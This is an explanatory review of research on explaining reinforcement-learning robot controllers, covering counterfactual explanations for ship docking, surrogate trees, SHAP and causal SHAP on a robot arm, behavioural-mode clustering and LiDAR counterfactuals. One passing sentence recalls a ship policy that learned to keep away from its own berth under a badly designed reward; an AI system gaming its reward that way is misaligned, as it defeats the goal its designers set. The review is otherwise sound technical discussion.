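Attributions show an operator which inputs mattered, but people often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. Counterfactual explanations, like the one for the refused bank loan, address that question. For a docking ship, an invented example would be "if the ship had been moving 0.2 metres per second more slowly, the bow thruster would have pushed half as hard". The loan explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a yes-or-no decision, but a thruster has a continuous range of settings, so somebody has to decide how large a difference in its setting is worth reporting.

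In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) use the tree to find the alternative state. The computer locates the leaf that contains the present state and ranks the other leaves by their distance from it in the tree. Starting with the nearest leaf, it searches each one for a state that is close to the present one but leads to a very different action, preferably with few inputs changed. (The printed formula rewards changing more inputs, but this must be a slip, since the text describes the opposite.) The computer then gives the chosen state to the network and records the network's action.

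This last step removes much of the worry about fidelity, because the action reported for a state is the one the network would take, even if a poor tree picked an uninteresting state. The explanation may still not be the best available. The ranking measures distance by branches rather than metres, so two ships a metre apart may be at opposite ends of the tree if the first cut runs between them. Gjærum and colleagues assume that the tree keeps similar regions together, and they accept that a different formula might find better counterfactuals.

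They timed the method on 250 states each for the docking policy and a network that balances a pendulum. An explanation took 0.036 seconds on average for docking and 0.21 seconds for the pendulum. Both are fast enough for live use, since a person needs longer to read the result.

The pendulum posed a harder problem because its inputs included the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the free end, which always lies on a circle around the pivot. If the search changes only one coordinate, the end nearly always leaves the circle, and the explanation describes a pendulum of a different length. Replacing the coordinates with an angle made every counterfactual physically possible. The search can also take relationships between inputs as constraints, if somebody can write them down.

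Gjærum and colleagues expect changing the inputs to be much harder for docking, and they don't demonstrate an equivalent fix. The method can therefore still produce impossible ship states, the same fault the group found in SHAP and LIME. The explanation would then use the network's genuine output for a situation that no operator will ever meet.

### How far a surrogate can be trusted

Independent evidence suggests that a low average error is a poor guide to how a surrogate will behave. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard tested a related kind of tree on three simple control games. In one, Cart Pole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each step, up to 500. The networks scored the full 500, but the trees that imitated them scored between 15 and 75, compared with about 21 for random play.

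The tree with the smallest prediction error in that game also had the lowest score. Its median error was 1.13 and it scored 15, while a tree that imitated a more robust network had an error of 1.34 and scored 75. Green and Sheppard think the weaker trees steered the game into states that the networks they imitated had never learned to handle well. In most of their tests, a network that handled noise better was also easier to imitate.

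These results don't transfer directly to Lekkas's group. The trees in the games predicted the value of each possible move instead of the move itself, and the docking trees came far closer to matching their network's performance. More importantly, the network, not the docking tree, steers the ship, so small errors in the tree can't build up and carry the ship off course. The warning does apply when something else, such as a gust or a faulty thruster, puts the ship in an unusual state, because the recorded runs contain few examples of such states. A fair test would disturb the ship on purpose and measure how closely the tree follows the network.

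Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) describe the counterfactual method in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of robots that explain themselves. They note that far fewer researchers have tackled explanations of actions a robot did not take. They add that the method suits low-level controllers because it links states to actions at a low level. It can show what would have made a thruster push less hard, but a captain who asks why the ship is docking now instead of waiting for a ferry to leave would need an explanation of the plan.

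## What did the work on robot arms and mobile robots add?

The docking studies were done only in simulation. Sindre Remman, EXAIGON's other doctoral student, worked with robots small enough for a laboratory, so Remman and Lekkas could try some of their policies and explanations on real machines.

### Teaching an arm to move a lever

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a small robot arm to turn a lever to a chosen angle. The lever starts at a random position, up to 57 degrees on either side of the middle, and the target is at least 23 degrees away. The policy receives 20 inputs, including the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position relative to the lever's base, and the lever's current and target angles. It controls three joints and the gripper.

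They used DDPG, the algorithm from the early ship-steering papers, with a reward of −1 for every time step until the lever is within 1.4 degrees of the target, and 0 once it is there. With a reward this sparse, the engineer doesn't have to define good progress, and so can't accidentally reward the wrong thing, as happened with the ship that kept away from its own berth. But an untrained arm hardly ever reaches the target by luck, so nearly every attempt earns the same score and the algorithm has little to learn from.

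Hindsight experience replay addresses this by relabelling failed attempts. If the target is 30 degrees and the arm leaves the lever at 12, the attempt fails, but the same movements would have succeeded with a target of 12. For each time step, the algorithm therefore stores four extra copies in which the target is an angle the lever reached later in that attempt, and recalculates the reward. Because the target is one of the policy's inputs, learning to reach 12 degrees can help it reach 30. The policy learns little from relabelling if the arm misses the lever altogether, since the angle never changes. To speed up training, half the attempts began with the gripper already in position on the lever.

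The policy trained for 1,500 attempts in PyBullet, a fast simulator that is inaccurate for this task, and then for 300 in Gazebo, which is slower but more realistic. It then ran on the real arm without further training. Remman and Lekkas ran five tests on each platform and give no success rate. The lever moved smoothly to its target in both simulators. The real arm did about as well in most runs, but it pushed the lever too far in three of the five, and in one of those it then reached too low and grabbed the lever's base. They attribute these errors mainly to inaccuracies in the simulated lever's friction and dimensions.

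### Dividing the credit

To explain the policy, they used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The calculation starts with every input hidden, when the best guess at a command is its average over some recorded data. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected command. That change depends on which inputs are already known, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

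φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

N is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the expected command when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the actual command and the average one.

With 20 inputs there are over half a million such sets for each input, so the software has to approximate. A network also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills each gap with values from the recorded data. It usually picks them without regard to the known inputs, as if all the inputs were independent. On a robot arm the inputs depend on each other, so the software may combine the joint angles from one moment with the gripper position from another, even though those angles would put the gripper somewhere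 else.

Remman and Lekkas explained one of the five runs on the real arm, using the other four as the recorded data. The lever's current and target angles got the most credit, as expected, followed by the gripper's distance from the lever's base. The joint angles got surprisingly little, although the policy moves those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the independence assumption had made the values inaccurate. The values may instead have been right, and the policy may have made little use of the joint angles. These angles determine where the gripper is, so a network that receives both could learn to rely mostly on the gripper's position.

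Beyond this ranking, they found it hard to interpret the plots in a way that would raise or lower anyone's trust in the policy. They did not test the explanations with users.

### Marginal and causal values

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2022) compares KernelSHAP, which assumes the inputs are independent, with causal SHAP, a variant that lets a known input affect the hidden ones.

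A small example shows the difference. Suppose a policy's output equals x1, but in the world x2 causes x1, and setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 2. All baselines are zero. At the moment to be explained, x2 is 1 and x1 is 2, so there are 2 units of credit to divide between x1 and x2.

| Order of revealing | Marginal credit (x1, x2) | Causal credit (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
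| x2, then x1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Average | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The methods differ only in the second row. In the marginal calculation, revealing x2 leaves x1 at its baseline, so the output stays at zero. In the causal calculation, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 2, which also raises the output, so x1 then adds nothing.

Marginal values show which inputs the network itself responds to, while causal values show what in the world led to the output, directly or indirectly. If an engineer wants to know whether a broken x2 sensor would disturb the output, the marginal values show that it wouldn't. Someone about to change x2 itself needs the causal values.

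Causal SHAP can't work out the causes for itself, so an engineer has to supply them. For this study, Remman and colleagues cut the policy's inputs to eight and put them in this order:

target angle → three joint angles → gripper opening and the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever → lever angle

Moving the joints moves the gripper, and the gripper moves the lever. They acknowledge that two of the links are wrong. The target doesn't affect any other input, and the joints don't necessarily affect how far the gripper is open, but the software could not leave these links out. The first error seems to have done little harm, because both methods gave the target about the same credit.

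They recorded 15 runs on the real arm and explained three moments: pushing the lever with the gripper closed, grasping it, and pulling it. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances. During the pull, those distances received over half of KernelSHAP's total credit for three of the four commands. During the grasp, KernelSHAP gave the lever's angle the most credit and causal SHAP gave it the least. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since grasping the lever depends on where it is. They think causal SHAP had passed some of the lever's credit back to the inputs before it in the order.

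They concluded that including causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because putting the joints ahead of the distances moves credit towards the joints by design. They also relied on their own intuition and did not test the explanations on other people. They expected the plots to be most useful to developers and data scientists, and suggested turning them into counterfactuals for everyone else.

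### Looking for modes of behaviour

Shapley values describe one decision at a time. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, looked for patterns over whole runs instead. They used Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car in a valley often has to roll back up one hill to gather enough energy to climb the other. Their version gives a reward of −1 for each time step and 100 for reaching the goal.

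They ran a trained policy from 100 starting states and recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer. These outputs are the policy's internal representation of its situation, and the last layer uses them to compute the action. They then used software to compress the outputs to 13 dimensions in a way meant to keep similar situations close together, split each run where its path through this space changed sharply, and group similar pieces. This produced 42 groups. Without the compression, they got 17 groups, some of which mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right.

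Two of the 42 groups led Remman and Lekkas to faults in the policy. In one run, the car accelerated towards the goal as if it had enough energy to get there, but fell short and rolled back. Forcing it to accelerate the other way for the first time step raised the score from 17 to 22, so it arrived five steps sooner. In another run, forcing the first three actions raised the score from 37 to 41. These gains come from two chosen starting points and don't show a general improvement in the policy. Remman and Lekkas admit that someone who understood such a simple problem could have found the faults without clustering.

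Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, then tried to move a policy from one mode to another. In a simulated moon landing, they picked a failed run and a successful one with similar internal representations at the start. A planner took over the engines in the failed run and steered the craft towards a state whose representation was closer to that of the successful run. One craft that had crashed, scoring −115, now landed and scored 241. Another had hovered without landing, and its score rose from −58 to 228. The planner could also turn good runs into failures.

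However, the planner also changed the craft's physical state. In the first case, it fired the main engine to slow the fall and the side engine to straighten the craft, which should make landing easier whatever happens inside the network. A second planner that aimed directly for a good speed and angle would have been a useful comparison. Both studies of modes used only simulations, and neither tested whether the results helped anyone else understand a policy.

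### A robot that steers by laser

Remman and Lekkas also worked with the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. It has a 2D LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object in every direction within a horizontal plane.

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied SHAP to a policy that drove a simulated TurtleBot3. Credits for separate laser readings are hard to read, so they grouped neighbouring points and coloured each group on a map by its average credit. Many decisions made sense, such as turning right because of an obstacle on the left. But the policy also used information that people could not interpret, and Remman and Lekkas suspected that it had overfitted to the map by learning peculiarities of that one place. They list the use of SHAP on LiDAR data and the coloured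 map as their contributions, which don't include a test with users.

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) explained a mobile robot's policy that had been trained in randomly generated surroundings to help it cope with new places. The policy receives 180 distance readings, one every 2 degrees, plus the distance and direction to its goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, each on a scale from −1 to 1. This time the explanations were counterfactuals. The user asks what surroundings would have made the robot do something else, such as reverse, and gives the range of commands that would count as doing so.

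Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, so trying to answer by adjusting the 180 readings separately until the command changes can produce a scan of an impossible object. For example, a box half a metre wide and one metre away covers about 28 degrees, or 14 readings. If a computer lengthens three of those and shortens two others, the new scan shows a box with slits through it and slivers of something hanging in front. The docking method could likewise produce impossible ship states.

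Remman and Lekkas therefore change the scene and calculate the scan from it. They describe each imaginary obstacle with six numbers, one for its type (circle or rectangle), three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. Five obstacles need 30 numbers, compared with 180 readings in the scan. The computer traces each laser beam to the point where it would hit an obstacle, then merges the result with the original scan. In one version, it keeps the shorter distance for each beam, which is what the sensor would measure if somebody put those objects in the room. In the other, an imaginary obstacle replaces whatever was there, even something closer. This allows larger changes, but the scene may be harder to build.

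A genetic algorithm searches for a suitable arrangement, starting with 100 random ones. It runs the policy on each merged scan and scores the result. An arrangement loses points if the command falls outside the requested range and, when the user wants a scene like the original, for each change to the scan. (The printed formula has a sign error that would reward changes, but the text is clear.) The algorithm rules out any obstacle too close to the sensor. It then combines good arrangements, randomly alters some of their numbers and repeats for up to 100 rounds. It needs only the controller's outputs, so it would work equally well on a conventional controller.

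Remman and Lekkas first compared their method with DiCE, a general-purpose counterfactual method, on an artificial scan with walls on both sides and the goal straight ahead. When they used DiCE to find what would make the robot reverse, it produced a noisy scatter of readings, and adjusting its settings didn't help. Their method produced a realistic scene. They concede that the comparison is arguably biased towards their method, which they had designed for this kind of data. The comparison also covers only one situation, and they judged realism by eye.

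### Cardboard boxes

Two further tests used the real robot. In the first, it stood in an open space with its goal ahead, and Remman and Lekkas again asked what would make it reverse. The algorithm generated ten answers, and the four shown all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box to match one of these answers, the robot began by reversing, as predicted.

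Next they tried to use the method to make the robot crash. With a large box in front of it, the robot reversed to the left, so they used the method to find what would make it drive forward. Oddly, the method indicated that more obstacles in front would do this. When they added a small box just to the right of the large one, the robot drove forward, but it then moved back and forth, turned right and got around both boxes.

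They present this as a limitation, because a counterfactual for one action may not predict what the robot does next. This matters for safety, since a collision usually takes a series of actions. But I still find this the most informative of their tests. Adding an obstacle ahead unexpectedly made the robot drive towards it, and the real robot did the same. A developer would want to know that even though the robot didn't crash.

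The last test used artificial scans to investigate the policy's habit of turning left. With a box 2.5 metres ahead, the robot turned left. The algorithm then generated 100 scenes in which the robot would turn right, and all of them had an obstacle on the left. Remman and Lekkas conclude that the policy turns left by default and turns right only if something is in the way. A user can learn from this how to overcome the habit, but not where it came from. The cause may lie in the training, which can't be examined with a method that uses only inputs and outputs.

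All three tests used the version that keeps the shorter distance, which can add objects but never remove them, so it can't show, for example, whether the robot would have gone straight on if the box hadn't been there. The method is also slow. The search took about 206 seconds in the open space and 40 seconds with the large box, while the tree-based method took a few hundredths of a second to explain a docking command. For now it suits developers studying a policy after the event, not someone supervising a moving robot. Remman and Lekkas call the results intuitive, but they did not check whether the scenes helped other people predict what the robot would do.

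Remman and Lekkas have since returned to the problem of single actions. NTNU's page *Sindre Benjamin Remman* lists their 2026 article in IEEE Access, *Realistic Multi-Step Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Based 2D LiDAR Robot Control*. Judging by its title, the article deals with explanations that cover several steps.
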